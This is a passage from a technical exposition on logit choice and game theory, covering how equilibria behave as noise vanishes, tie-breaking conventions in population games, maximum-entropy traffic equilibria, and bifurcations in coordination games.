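The default weight works like a bonus of ln(q/(1 − q))/λ for activating. With q = 0.8, the bonus is 0.14 at λ = 10 and 0.0014 at λ = 1000. In the entry game, it raises the share at which an agent is equally likely to enter or stay out from 0.7 to 0.84 at λ = 10 and to 0.7014 at λ = 1000. In the limit, the bonus affects choice only at the tie. A fixed preference for entering worth 0.05 would not shrink as λ grows, and would move the threshold itself to 0.75.

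The agent also chooses the default weights q. Matějka and McKay show that the best q maximises the expected log-sum-exp of the payoffs, with the default weights inside the sum. Suppose a newcomer to the entry game thinks every share of entrants is equally likely. Entering is then better with probability 0.7 and has the higher expected payoff. If λ is below about 6, information is not worth gathering, and the newcomer always enters, even when the market is full. The best default weight on entering is 0.85 at λ = 10 and 0.71 at λ = 100.

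As λ grows without bound, q approaches 0.7, the probability that entering is better. For other beliefs, q likewise approaches the probability that entering is better, given that the two actions do not tie. An agent with near-perfect information therefore enters at an exact tie with probability close to 0.7, because of its beliefs about cases that are not ties. When information is free, the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes a best action, so the probability of entering at a tie again depends on taking the limit rather than starting with free information.

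In this model, someone who knows beforehand that two doors lead to the same market treats them as one option, so adding a door does not bring in more entrants. The results depend on measuring the cost of information by entropy, as Matějka and McKay acknowledge.

### Exact maximisers with different thresholds

Everyone may instead be maximising exactly, all the time, with slightly different tastes. Suppose person i dislikes activating by an amount θᵢ, so that this person activates whenever the gap g is larger than θᵢ. If the tastes have a logistic distribution centred on zero, the share of people with θᵢ below g is

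1 / (1 + exp(−λg)).

This is the logit curve again, but now it describes a whole population, and λ measures how similar people's tastes are. The standard deviation of tastes is about 1.81/λ. In the entry game, person i enters as long as the share of entrants is below a personal threshold, 0.7 − θᵢ. These thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.18 at λ = 10 and 0.018 at λ = 100. As λ goes to infinity, all the thresholds converge to 0.7 because people's tastes become identical, not because anyone becomes more rational.

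John Harsanyi used such private tastes in 1973 to explain equilibria in which players seem to randomise. Each player's payoffs vary slightly in a way that only that player sees. Hofbauer and Sandholm note in their 2005 paper on population games that there is a unique best response after almost every draw. So the choices look random to an outsider, though no player is randomising. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots, each person has a threshold for how many others must join first.

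Observing the same people repeatedly would distinguish this account from random shocks, but recording only the total number of entrants would not. In the entry game at λ = 10, 73 percent of agents enter when the share of entrants is 60 percent. If people have fixed tastes, the same 73 percent enter every time. If each choice comes with a new shock, every person enters with probability 73 percent and makes the same choice on two occasions with probability only 61 percent.

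McFadden argued that the two accounts are formally equivalent, because one person who draws new tastes for every choice gives the same data as a series of new people with fixed tastes who each choose once. In *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) object that this is generally wrong when people influence one another, because payoffs change as others decide. They find that the two accounts give the same aggregate behaviour and equilibria essentially only if the choice curve matches the distribution of tastes, people reach equilibrium by repeatedly responding to the current share choosing each option, and the population is infinite.

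Even then, the equilibria and the one half at the tie mean different things under fixed tastes and fresh shocks. With fixed tastes, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game among people who differ, so nobody wants to switch. With fresh shocks, individuals keep switching while the share activating stays constant. With fixed tastes, the one half at the tie is the fraction of people whose slight preference favours activating, and they are the same people every time.

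### Populations with several values of λ

People may also differ in how precisely they choose. Suppose a share w of the population maximises exactly and everyone else follows the logit rule with the same finite λ. The share that activates at gap g is

- w + (1 − w)/(1 + exp(−λg)) if g is positive,
- (1 − w)/(1 + exp(−λg)) if g is negative.

As the gap shrinks to zero, these shares approach (1 + w)/2 and (1 − w)/2. The aggregate curve therefore jumps by exactly w at the tie, whatever the λ of the other agents. With w = 0.4 in the entry game, 70 percent want to enter when the share of entrants is just below 0.7 and 30 percent when it is just above, so neither a smooth logit curve nor a full step fits this population. At the tie, every value from 30 to 70 percent is consistent with the model, because the exact maximisers are indifferent.

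One measurement is not enough to identify the mixture. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman 2011) re-examines a 1972 experiment by Guyer and Rapoport in which one action always paid 1 more than the other, and 90 percent of choices were for the better one. If everyone has the same λ, it must be ln 9, about 2.2. But the data fit equally well if half the people have λ close to ln 4, about 1.4, and choose correctly 80 percent of the time, while the other half almost never make a mistake.

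The two explanations give very different predictions when the stakes change. If all payoffs were 100 times smaller, a population with λ = 2.2 would choose the better action 50.5 percent of the time. Golman's mixed population, in which half have λ = 1.39 and half have λ = 461, would choose it about 75 percent of the time, and an analyst who assumed a single λ would estimate it at about 108. An estimated λ that changes with the stakes may therefore reflect a mixed population in which nobody's λ has changed.

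Golman proves that with two actions the fitted λ is below the population's average unless everyone has the same λ. It approaches the average as the payoff gap shrinks to zero. As the gap grows, it falls towards the lowest λ in the population, because almost all of the remaining mistakes come from the least precise people.

Wang, Phi and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality*, apply the idea to a coordination game on a network of humans and machines, with a lower λ for the humans. The designer has a fixed number of links to assign and wants as many agents as possible to activate. In the best network, the chance of a link between two agents depends only on whether each is a human or a machine. Wang and colleagues derive this for λ below 4, which guarantees a single steady state. Choices in this range are far from the step, since even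 at λ = 4 an agent with an advantage of 0.5 chooses wrongly 12 percent of the time. If the machines' λ went to infinity while the humans' stayed fixed, and all agents were linked equally, the aggregate curve would jump by the machines' share of the population.

### Rules that never become a step

The simplest version of Luce's rule, in which probabilities are proportional to payoffs, has no parameter that could make choices more sensitive to payoff differences. In the entry game, when 60 percent have entered, entering pays 0.6 and staying out pays 0.5, so an agent enters with probability 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. Multiplying all payoffs by a thousand leaves this probability unchanged.

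If the odds of activating are (F₁/F₀)^λ, the step returns as λ grows. Goeree and colleagues derive this rule from shocks that multiply payoffs instead of adding to them, as they might if people misjudge amounts by a percentage. At λ = 10 the agent in the example enters with probability 0.86, and the probability tends to 1 as λ grows. At a tie the probability is 1/2. Multiplying both payoffs by the same factor still has no effect, so under this rule the limit of perfect rationality differs from the limit of large payoffs.

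A rule can also have a noise parameter that goes to zero without producing a step. Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Yoshioka (2024), in *A rational logit dynamic for decision-making under uncertainty*, replace the exponential in the logit rule with

(κz + √(κ²z² + 1))^(1/κ), where z = λ × payoff

and κ is a number between 0 and 1. As κ goes to 0 this becomes the ordinary exponential. For any larger κ it grows only like a power of z. They prove, for games with a continuous range of actions and payoffs above some positive level, that the choice probabilities then approach a ratio of powers as the noise vanishes. With two actions and positive payoffs, the odds tend to (F₁/F₀) raised to the power 1/κ. In the example, the limiting probability of entering is 0.86 for κ = 0.1 and 0.59 for κ = 0.5. For κ = 1 it is 0.545, which is Luce's simple ratio.

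Noise persists as λ grows because this rule is the logit rule applied to compressed payoffs. For large payoffs the compression is nearly logarithmic, so raising λ tenfold adds the same amount to both transformed payoffs and leaves their difference almost unchanged. Yoshioka and colleagues attribute the persistence of noise to its heavy tail. A heavy tail is not enough, because mistakes also disappear slowly under the logarithmic cost, which still produces a step. Shocks added to payoffs always become negligible as λ grows, but by Hofbauer and Sandholm's result about proportional weights, they cannot generate this rule for any κ above 0.

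Yoshioka and colleagues fitted their model to catches in an annual net-fishing contest on the Hii River in Japan, and the best fit had κ = 1 and λ = 100. For the entry game with 60 percent in the market, these values give a 0.545 probability of entering, while the logit rule with λ = 100 gives 0.99995. The fishing data only weakly support this difference, since the researchers adjusted four parameters by trial and error to match two numbers, the average catch and its standard deviation.

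## Tie-breaking in a population and equilibrium at the threshold

An indifferent agent loses nothing by entering a market, staying out or tossing a coin, so a model of one person can use any tie-breaking convention. In a population, the convention matters because it determines how many people enter. The entry game, where the payoff gap is 0.7 − x and x is the share who enter, can be in equilibrium only at x = 0.7. Everyone is indifferent at that point, and most conventions would send a different share into the market.

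### Conventions for indifferent agents

In its limit at a fixed share, the logit rule has an indifferent agent activate with probability one half. Other models break ties differently. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), agents in a coordination game observe a few others and respond to what they see, and every tie goes to the same action. If that action is activating, indifferent agents always activate. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) models agents on a network, with tie-breaking rules that include taking the lowest-numbered of the tied choices, keeping one's current choice, copying another agent and doing the opposite of a neighbour. The best-response correspondence has no tie-breaking rule, so an indifferent agent may activate with any probability.

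In the entry game, everyone wants to enter when the share of entrants x is below 0.7, and nobody does when it is above 0.7. Neither case can be an equilibrium, because the share would then be 1 or 0, respectively. That leaves x = 0.7, where agents are indifferent, and this is an equilibrium only if exactly 70 percent of them enter.

| Convention at a tie | Share entering at x = 0.7 | Equilibrium? |
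|---|---|---|
| Activate with probability one half | 0.5 | No |
| Always activate | 1 | No |
| Never activate | 0 | No |
| Lowest-numbered action | 1 or 0, depending on the numbering | No |
| Do the opposite of a random other agent | 0.3 | No |
| Keep the current action | 0.7 | Yes |
| Copy a random other agent | 0.7 | Yes |
| Any probability (set-valued rule) | Anything from 0 to 1 | Yes |

A step function with a fixed value at the tie therefore has an equilibrium in this game only if that value is 0.7. The required value changes with the payoffs. If the market became slightly more attractive and the gap changed to 0.8 − x, the value would have to be 0.8.

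When payoffs tie, keeping one's current action and copying someone else both work because they preserve the existing share. But neither rule depends on payoffs alone, since the agent's choice also depends on its own past action or on the person it copies.

The set-valued rule always has an equilibrium, because its equilibria are the Nash equilibria and every two-action game has at least one. However, the rule does not determine what an indifferent individual chooses.

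The set-valued rule for a continuous population also covers randomised tie-breaking. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) deals with finite populations whose members copy the highest earner. If they flip a coin when two strategies earn the same, the expected change in the population is halfway between the changes that occur when one strategy or the other earns more. The set-valued rule contains that midpoint and everything else between the two changes.

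Tie-breaking conventions have the most influence when two actions tie in every state. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives an example from fictitious play, a learning process in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's past choices. Two of a player's actions are always equally good, and the payoffs stay the same while the tie-breaking rule varies. If the player takes the lowest-numbered action, the record of play converges to that action alone. If the player picks at random, it converges to an even split. Under a third rule, the record never settles and keeps returning to both an even split and a split of one third to two thirds.

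### Limits of logit equilibria are Nash equilibria

At every finite λ, the entry game has a logit equilibrium, a share of entrants that the logit rule reproduces when everyone responds to that share. Following these equilibria as λ grows avoids the need to choose a tie-breaking convention. The shares they approach are called limit logit equilibria, and all are Nash equilibria.

To prove this for two actions, we take a logit equilibrium for each λ in a sequence that grows without bound, and we suppose that the equilibrium shares approach x.

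- If g(x) > 0, the gap is continuous, so at nearby shares it is at least g(x)/2. The share who do not activate is then below exp(−λg(x)/2), which goes to zero. So x = 1, and activating pays more there, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.
- If g(x) < 0, the same argument gives x = 0, where not activating pays more.
- If g(x) = 0, both actions pay the same, and every share is a best response.

With more actions, suppose that some action keeps a positive share in the limit but has a payoff there that is lower than another action's by d > 0. Close to the limit, its payoff is lower by at least d/2, so its logit probability is below exp(−λd/2). Its share must then go to zero as λ → ∞, which contradicts the assumption.

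At least one such limit always exists. The logit rule is continuous and gives a probability between 0 and 1, so at every λ it maps some share to itself, and any sequence of shares between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence. McKelvey and Palfrey proved the corresponding result for ordinary games in 1995.

In the entry game, the equilibria converge to 0.7 as λ grows, but the limiting step function has no equilibrium if its value at the tie is one half. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting step function. The two can differ because the logit curves do not converge uniformly near the tie, so a share that moves as λ grows can have a different limiting probability of entry from a share that stays at 0.7.

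### How quickly the equilibrium approaches the threshold

A share x is a logit equilibrium when the odds x/(1 − x) equal exp(λg(x)). Taking logarithms gives

g(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) / λ.

Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, uses an interpretation of this equation that goes back to Hofbauer and Sandholm, in which a logit equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game that adds −ln(its share)/λ to each action's payoff. This bonus is larger for less popular actions. When 70 percent enter, it is 0.36/λ for entering and 1.20/λ for staying out. The real payoff from entering must therefore be about 0.85/λ higher than the real payoff from staying out, which in the entry game happens only when the market is less full than at the point where the two real payoffs are equal.

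To turn this into a formula, suppose the gap crosses zero at x̂ with slope g′(x̂), which is not zero. Near x̂ the left side is approximately g′(x̂)(x − x̂), and the logarithm on the right is approximately its value at x̂. So

x ≈ x̂ + ln(x̂ / (1 − x̂)) / (λ g′(x̂)).

By the implicit function theorem, a logit equilibrium exists near x̂ for large λ, and the error in the formula shrinks like 1/λ². For the entry game, x̂ = 0.7 and the slope is −1, so the formula gives x ≈ 0.7 − 0.847/λ.

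| λ | Logit equilibrium | Formula | Payoff gap | λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | −0.147 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.642 | 0.615 | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.6919 | 0.6915 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
| 1000 | 0.69916 | 0.69915 | 0.00084 | 0.84 |

The formula fails at λ = 1, where it gives a negative share. At λ = 10 it gives 0.615 instead of 0.64, and at λ = 100 its value and the correct one both round to 0.692. Most of the error at λ = 10 comes from holding the logarithm constant. Letting it vary with x replaces 0.847/λ with 0.847/(λ + 4.76), which gives 0.643.

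The last column of the table shows why the equilibrium share can approach 0.7 even though a logit agent at an exact tie enters half the time. The gap shrinks like 1/λ, so λ times the gap approaches ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, the value at which the logit rule gives a probability of 0.7. At any finite λ, the population stops just short of the threshold. This leaves a small payoff advantage to entering, which is enough for about 70 percent of agents to enter when λ is large. At λ = 100, the 31 percent who stay out each lose 0.0081 by choosing the worse action.

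When the threshold is one half, as in the Hawk-Dove game, the logarithm is zero, so the logit equilibrium is exactly one half at every λ and the one-half convention is correct. The equilibrium converges more slowly as λ grows if the gap crosses zero at the threshold with zero slope. If g(x) = −(x − 0.7)³, the distance from the threshold shrinks like the cube root of 1/λ, and at λ = 1000 the equilibrium is still about 0.08 below 0.7.

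The same reasoning works for other kinds of noise. If agents activate with probability G(λg), where G is continuous and strictly increasing from 0 to 1, the equilibrium condition is λg(x) = G⁻¹(x). The logarithm in the formula becomes G⁻¹(x̂), and the share still tends to x̂. The probability at a tie, G(0), affects only which side the share approaches the threshold from and how far the share is from it. For example, agents with a fixed default weight of 0.8 on entering enter 80 percent of the time at an exact tie. In equilibrium, about 70.5 percent enter at λ = 100, and the share falls toward 70 percent as λ grows.

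In equilibrium, the share of entrants also approaches 0.7 as λ grows, whether the market has one door or two identical doors listed as separate actions. The second door only changes the distance from the threshold, from 0.847/λ to 0.154/λ. When the share was held fixed at 0.7, adding the second door sent two thirds of logit agents into the market instead of one half.

### Are ties too rare to matter?

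If two payoffs come from measurements, costs or prices that vary continuously, the chance that they are exactly equal is zero. A convention for ties therefore has no practical effect for one person facing two given payoffs.

Ties persist in the entry game because the payoffs depend on what people do. When entering has the higher payoff, more people enter, which lowers that payoff until the advantage is gone. Changing the payoffs slightly moves the tie but does not remove it. For example, raising the value of the market by 0.01 moves the tie from x = 0.7 to x = 0.71. Ties also survive small payoff changes at any other equilibrium in which both actions are in use.

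Payoffs in whole units also produce ties. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (2025) studies two players who take turns removing counters from a heap, each trying to collect as many as possible. If a player may remove three or five counters at a time and the heap has 14, the player who moves first ends up with eight counters whichever number they remove first. The opponent ends up with five if the first player starts by removing five, and with six if the first player starts by removing three. The first player's tie-breaking rule therefore affects the opponent's payoff but not their own.

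Agents who judge the population from small samples often face ties, even when the population itself is not at the threshold. Suppose an agent in the entry game looks at ten others chosen at random, takes the share of entrants among them as the true share, and maximises exactly. The two actions tie whenever seven of the ten have entered. If 70 percent of the population has entered, 27 percent of agents face a tie.

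The population is in equilibrium when the share of agents whose sample leads them to enter equals the share who have entered. In equilibrium, 60.5 percent enter if tied agents stay out, 63.9 percent if they flip a coin, and 67.7 percent if they enter. The tie-breaking convention moves the result by about seven percentage points even though these agents have no logit noise. The set-valued rule, which gave a single equilibrium under full information, now makes every share between 60.5 and 67.7 percent an equilibrium, because agents with a tied sample can split in any proportion.

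Adding logit noise and then removing it selects one of these shares. An agent whose sample has seven entrants in ten sees a payoff gap of exactly zero, and so enters with probability one half at every λ. The gap stays fixed as λ rises because it depends on the number of entrants in the sample, which is a whole number. The equilibrium share therefore approaches 63.9 percent, the same as when tied agents flip a fair coin. One half is thus the right convention for ties in samples, though it is wrong for the population as a whole.

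The tie-breaking convention matters less as samples grow. For large samples of k people and negligible logit noise, Osawa's results imply that the equilibrium is about 0.24/√k below the threshold. With a sample of 100, about 8 percent of agents face a tie, and the choice of convention moves the share by less than one percentage point. Some sample sizes rule out ties. In this game, an agent who samples eleven people never faces one, because 70 percent of eleven is not a whole number.

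Samples of two in a coordination game give a more extreme example. Suppose activating is better when more than half the population activates, with a gap of 2x − 1. Agents who see two activators activate, agents who see none do not, and agents who see one of each are indifferent. The share who activate is

x² + 2x(1 − x)s,

where s is the probability of activating at a tie. With s = 1/2 this equals x, so every share is an equilibrium. With s = 1 or s = 0, the only equilibria are the two extremes, where everyone activates or nobody does. Osawa proves that with samples of two there is exactly one logit equilibrium at every finite λ in any two-action game. Here it is one half, and it stays there as λ grows.

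People can also sample payoffs directly. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, begin with a newcomer who tries each road to work several times and then keeps to the one that did best on average. They expect people in laboratory experiments to try each action only two or three times. If two roads are each clear on half of all mornings, a newcomer who tries each road three times sees the same number of clear mornings on both 31 percent of the time.

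Arigapudi and colleagues prove results that hold for any tie-breaking rule, but they have to exclude one borderline case. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone cooperator loses l. An agent tries each action k times and picks the one with the higher average payoff. Suppose almost everyone defects and the agent meets a single cooperator while trying cooperation. Those k trials earn 1 − (k − 1)l in total. If l = 1/(k − 1), the total is zero, so cooperating ties with defecting against k defectors.

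When a small share ε of the population cooperates, a fraction of about kε of the agents who reconsider their choice faces this tie. If they flip a coin, a fraction of about kε/2 takes up cooperation. For k ≥ 3, this is more than the fraction ε of cooperators they replace, so cooperation spreads. At k = 2, the exact fraction is slightly below ε, so cooperation dies out. Cooperation also spreads at k = 2 if tied agents always cooperate, but it dies out for every k if they always defect.

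### An epidemic with no equilibrium at the limit

Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, adopt the one-half convention in a model of disease. People who recover can catch the infection again, and everyone chooses whether to keep their distance from others. Let I be the infected share and x the share who keep their distance, which is the activating choice here. The infected share changes at the rate

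β(1 − x)I(1 − I) − γI,

where β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. Distancing reduces transmission. The payoff from distancing depends on how common the infection is, and people choose by the logit rule.

Take a transmission rate of 5, a recovery rate of 1, and an advantage to defection (not distancing) of 1 − 2I, which is within the range of payoffs the model allows. Distancing then pays more when over half the population is infected. At an endemic equilibrium, one where the disease persists, infections and recoveries balance, which requires

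I = 1 − 1/(5(1 − x)).

Substituting this into the payoffs gives a gap in favour of distancing of

g(x) = 2I − 1 = 1 − 0.4/(1 − x).

The gap is zero at x = 0.6, where I = 0.5. More distancing means fewer infections and so less reason to distance, so the game works like the entry game with a curved payoff gap. Its slope at the threshold is −2.5, and the formula gives x ≈ 0.6 − 0.162/λ. The exact logit equilibria are

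- x = 0.535 and I = 0.570 at λ = 1,
- x = 0.586 and I = 0.517 at λ = 10,
- x = 0.598 and I = 0.502 at λ = 100.

The logit equilibria approach x = 0.6 and I = 0.5. Under the pointwise limit of the logit rule, people distance if I is above 0.5, do not if it is below, and distance with probability one half if it is exactly 0.5. This rule has no endemic equilibrium. If nobody distances, 80 percent of people are infected, and everyone would want to distance. If everyone distances, the infection dies out. If half distance, the infected share is 0.6, not the 0.5 needed for a tie, so everyone would again want to distance. The only equilibrium has no infection and no distancing, and any small outbreak would upset it.

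Maitra and colleagues note that endemic equilibria exist at every sufficiently large finite λ, that these accumulate at a tie where the share is not one half, and that the equilibrium is missing because of the pointwise convention. With the set-valued best response, the equilibrium exists at x = 0.6.

Varying the transmission rate β shows how arbitrary the one-half rule is. With recovery still at 1, the rule has an endemic equilibrium for β between 1 and 2, where nobody distances and the infected share stays below one half. For β above 2 it has no endemic equilibrium, except at exactly 4, where the share of people who must distance to keep the infected share at one half happens to be one half. Under the set-valued rule, the infected share is one half at every β above 2 and a share 1 − 2/β of people distance, so a small change in β changes behaviour only slightly.

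The convention does not affect their main result, which concerns finite λ. When people choose imprecisely, many distance even though it is not in their interest, and this can stop the disease. In one numerical case, with transmission 0.75 and recovery 0.45, the infection dies out if it starts small and λ is below about 1.69.

### Who activates when everyone is indifferent

At the threshold of the entry game, the theory determines that 70 percent of people enter but not who they are. The same 70 percent might enter every day while the rest always stay out. Each person might instead enter on their own random 70 percent of days. Or half the population might always enter while the other half enters 40 percent of the time. In a continuous population, all these patterns produce the same share of entrants, the same congestion and the same payoff of 0.5 for everyone, so nobody has a reason to switch.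 In a town of 1,000 people, there are more than 10²⁶³ groups of 700 who could enter.

David Schmeidler proved in 1973 that a game with a continuum of players always has an equilibrium in which almost every player picks a single action, provided that each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on the share of players taking each action. This removes a common difficulty with mixed equilibria in two-player games, where each player must use exactly the probabilities that keep the other indifferent, although neither gains anything by doing so. In a large population, 0.7 can mean that 70% of people enter and the rest stay out, without anyone randomising.

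A limit logit equilibrium gives the same share. The entrants change from day to day if each choice comes with fresh shocks, but stay the same if tastes are fixed, even as the differences in taste shrink towards zero. In either case, agents do not need to know that 0.7 is the share that makes everyone indifferent, because the small payoff gap that remains at each λ leads them to split in the right proportions.

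### Many equilibria with the same traffic

With more than two actions, even the shares may not be unique. Suppose drivers travel from A to B on one of two identical roads, 1 and 2, and then from B to C on one of two identical roads, 3 and 4. The delay on each road rises with its traffic. There are four routes: 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4.

In equilibrium each road must carry half the drivers, since otherwise some could save time by switching. This determines the traffic on each road but not on each route. If a share a of drivers takes route 1–3, then 1/2 − a take route 1–4, 1/2 − a take route 2–3, and a take route 2–4. Every a from 0 to 1/2 gives a Nash equilibrium. At a = 1/2, drivers use only routes 1–3 and 2–4, and at a = 0 they use only routes 1–4 and 2–3.

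Logit choice has only one equilibrium here. The delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its two roads, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability of choosing a route is the probability of choosing its first road times the probability of choosing its second. Drivers therefore choose as if they decided separately at A and at B. Since delays rise with traffic, drivers split evenly between the two identical roads at each point, so each route has a share of 1/4 at every λ, and the limit is a = 1/4.

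Of all the Nash equilibria, this one has the highest entropy. Entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when a = 1/4, 1.19 when a = 0.4, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when a is 0 or 1/2. For routing games in general, the reason is a formula that Qiao and Sun (2026), in *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution*, derive as the large-population limit of a model with individual drivers. Let P be the potential of the traffic pattern, which is the area under each road's delay curve up to its current traffic, added up over all the roads. Its slope, as drivers move from one route to another, is the difference between the two routes' delays. Logit equilibrium minimises

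P − (entropy)/λ.

When delays never fall as traffic rises, the Nash equilibria are exactly the patterns that minimise P. The logit equilibrium at a given λ instead minimises P minus entropy divided by λ. Its value of P is at least as high as that of any Nash equilibrium, so its entropy must be at least as high too. This holds at every λ and therefore in the limit. The limit is itself a Nash equilibrium, so it has the greatest entropy of all the Nash equilibria. Only one Nash equilibrium has this property, because the Nash equilibria form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave.

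Vanishing noise still selects among the Nash equilibria because the potential is the same at all of them. At a tie between two actions, an entropy reward of any positive size gives each action probability one half. Here the entropy reward selects only among traffic patterns in which all used routes are equally fast.

Splitting drivers equally among all tied routes also gives 1/4 each in this example, but only because the roads are identical. Cianfanelli and Como give a version with unequal roads and two equally large groups of drivers, one of which cares twice as much about congestion as the other. In equilibrium, all the less sensitive drivers take roads 1 and 3. The more sensitive drivers are indifferent among all four routes, but only a quarter of them can use road 1 and only a quarter can use road 3, so the share of them on route 1–3 can be anything from 0 to 1/4. They plot the logit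 equilibria and find that these approach one of the infinitely many Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

The product rule determines which one. A quarter of the more sensitive drivers take road 1 and a quarter take road 3, so their shares are 1/16 on route 1–3, 3/16 each on routes 1–4 and 2–3, and 9/16 on route 2–4. Splitting these drivers equally among the four tied routes would put half of them on road 1, making it slower than road 2.

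Transport planners use maximum entropy because they need to know route flows, for example to work out whose journeys a road closure would affect, and equilibrium determines only the traffic on each road. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) proves that the entropy-maximising flows satisfy a condition called proportionality, which means that travellers with different origins and destinations split in the same ratio when they face the same choice between two stretches of road. In the example with identical roads, drivers from road 1 and drivers from road 2 divide between roads 3 and 4 in the same ratio. Proportionality does not imply maximum entropy in every network, but it comes close to doing so in practice. In the textbook's example, it removes 99.9999 percent of the degrees of freedom in the route flows, leaving 91.

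Drivers who learn from experience may not reach the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem*, study drivers who keep a running total of each route's travel cost and apply the logit rule to the totals. They prove that the drivers reach the maximum-entropy equilibrium if they start with no information about the routes, and so choose each with equal probability, or if they all get their information from the same source in a way that satisfies a general form of proportionality.

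With two pairs of identical roads, the shares the drivers settle on depend on the shares they start with. Each day's delays add the same amount to the combined total for routes 1–3 and 2–4 as to the combined total for routes 1–4 and 2–3, because each pair of routes uses every road once. So the ratio of the product of the shares on routes 1–3 and 2–4 to the product of the shares on the other two routes never changes. If the drivers start with an equal share on each route, the ratio is 1 and they finish at a = 1/4. If they start with 60 percent on route 1–3, 10 percent on 1–4, 20 percent on 2–3 and 10 percent on 2–4, the ratio is 3. They can then settle only where a/(1/2 − a) is the square root of 3, which puts 31.7 percent of drivers on each of routes 1–3 and 2–4, and 18.3 percent on each of the others.

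## Coordination games with several equilibria

In the routing example, logit choice led to one Nash equilibrium out of a continuum. The coordination game, where the gap is (1 + γ)x − γ, has only three Nash equilibria, in which nobody activates, everybody activates, or exactly the threshold share x̂ = γ/(1 + γ) activates. Gavin and colleagues prove that each of the three is a limit of logit equilibria as λ grows. To select one, a theorist has to pick a starting point at small λ and follow one equilibrium continuously as λ rises.

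### From one logit equilibrium to three

The curve of the probability of activating against the share x who currently activate crosses the diagonal at the logit equilibria. When the two standards are equally good (γ = 1), the gap is 2x − 1. At λ = 0 the curve is a flat line at one half and crosses the diagonal once. As λ rises, it bends into an S that still passes through the centre of the graph, where its slope is λ/2.

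For γ = 1, the critical value is λ = 2. Up to that value, the S-curve is no steeper than the diagonal at the centre, and one half is the only equilibrium. For larger λ, the curve rises above the diagonal just to the right of the centre. It must cross back below the diagonal before x = 1, because a logit agent never activates with certainty, and by symmetry there is a matching crossing on the left. The two new equilibria move apart quickly as λ increases, and at λ = 2.1 they are at 0.315 and 0.685.

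If the second standard is twice as good (γ = 2), the picture changes:

| λ | Logit equilibria, γ = 1 | Logit equilibria, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.5, 0.929 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 | 0.0003, 0.765, 0.976 |
| 5 | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 | 0.00005, 0.735, 0.993 |

For γ = 2 the original equilibrium never splits. It slides towards zero, and two new ones appear together a long way off. To see where, divide the equilibrium condition ln(x/(1 − x)) = λg(x) by the gap:

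λ = ln(x/(1 − x)) / g(x).

Every share with a non-zero gap is a logit equilibrium at exactly one λ, provided that the right-hand side is not negative. For γ = 2, the right-hand side is negative between 1/2 and the threshold of 2/3, so no share in that range is an equilibrium at any λ. Above 2/3, it is very large near both ends of the range and has a minimum of 3.11 at x = 0.878. The S-shaped curve therefore just touches the diagonal at 0.878 when λ = 3.11, and for any larger λ it crosses the diagonal twice above 2/3. As λ grows, one crossing tends to 1 and the other to 2/3.

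Mathematicians call this event a fold, and the symmetric three-way split at γ = 1 a pitchfork. Gavin and colleagues describe coordination games in general as having a pitchfork, but their theorem gives exactly two equilibria at the critical λ whenever the standards differ in quality, which is a fold. Even with a difference as small as γ = 1.1, the new pair appears at λ = 2.29 and x = 0.705, away from the old equilibrium at x = 0.13.

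Harris, McCallum and Harre prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that folds and cusps are the only bifurcations possible in games with two players and two choices each. (A cusp is a point where two folds meet, as they do at γ = 1.) They also find that some games with a single Nash equilibrium, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, have several logit equilibria at intermediate λ. This requires two players who can behave differently. Gavin and colleagues show that in a single population with random pairing, only coordination games have more than one logit equilibrium.

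### The Brock–Durlauf model of social interactions

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf studied the same mathematics as a model of conformity. Each person chooses +1 or −1, for example whether or not to join a strike, and m is the average choice, so m = 2x − 1. Choosing +1 pays h + Jm and choosing −1 pays the negative of that. Here h is a private reason to prefer +1, and J measures how much people want to match the average. The payoff gap is 2(h + Jm), and the logit rule with β in place of λ gives

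m = tanh(β(h + Jm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. If h = 0, the right-hand side has slope βJ at m = 0, so there are three equilibria when βJ > 1 and one otherwise. The coordination game is the case β = λ, J = (1 + γ)/4 and h = (1 − γ)/4. At γ = 1 this makes J equal to 1/2, and the condition βJ = 1 becomes λ = 2.

With a private preference, βJ > 1 is necessary but not sufficient. The fold lies where the slope βJ(1 − m²) equals 1, at a distance m* = √(1 − 1/(βJ)) from zero. Putting this back into the equation shows that three equilibria exist only if

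β|h| < βJm* − artanh(m*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For γ = 2 the two sides become equal at βJ = 2.33, which is again λ = 3.11.

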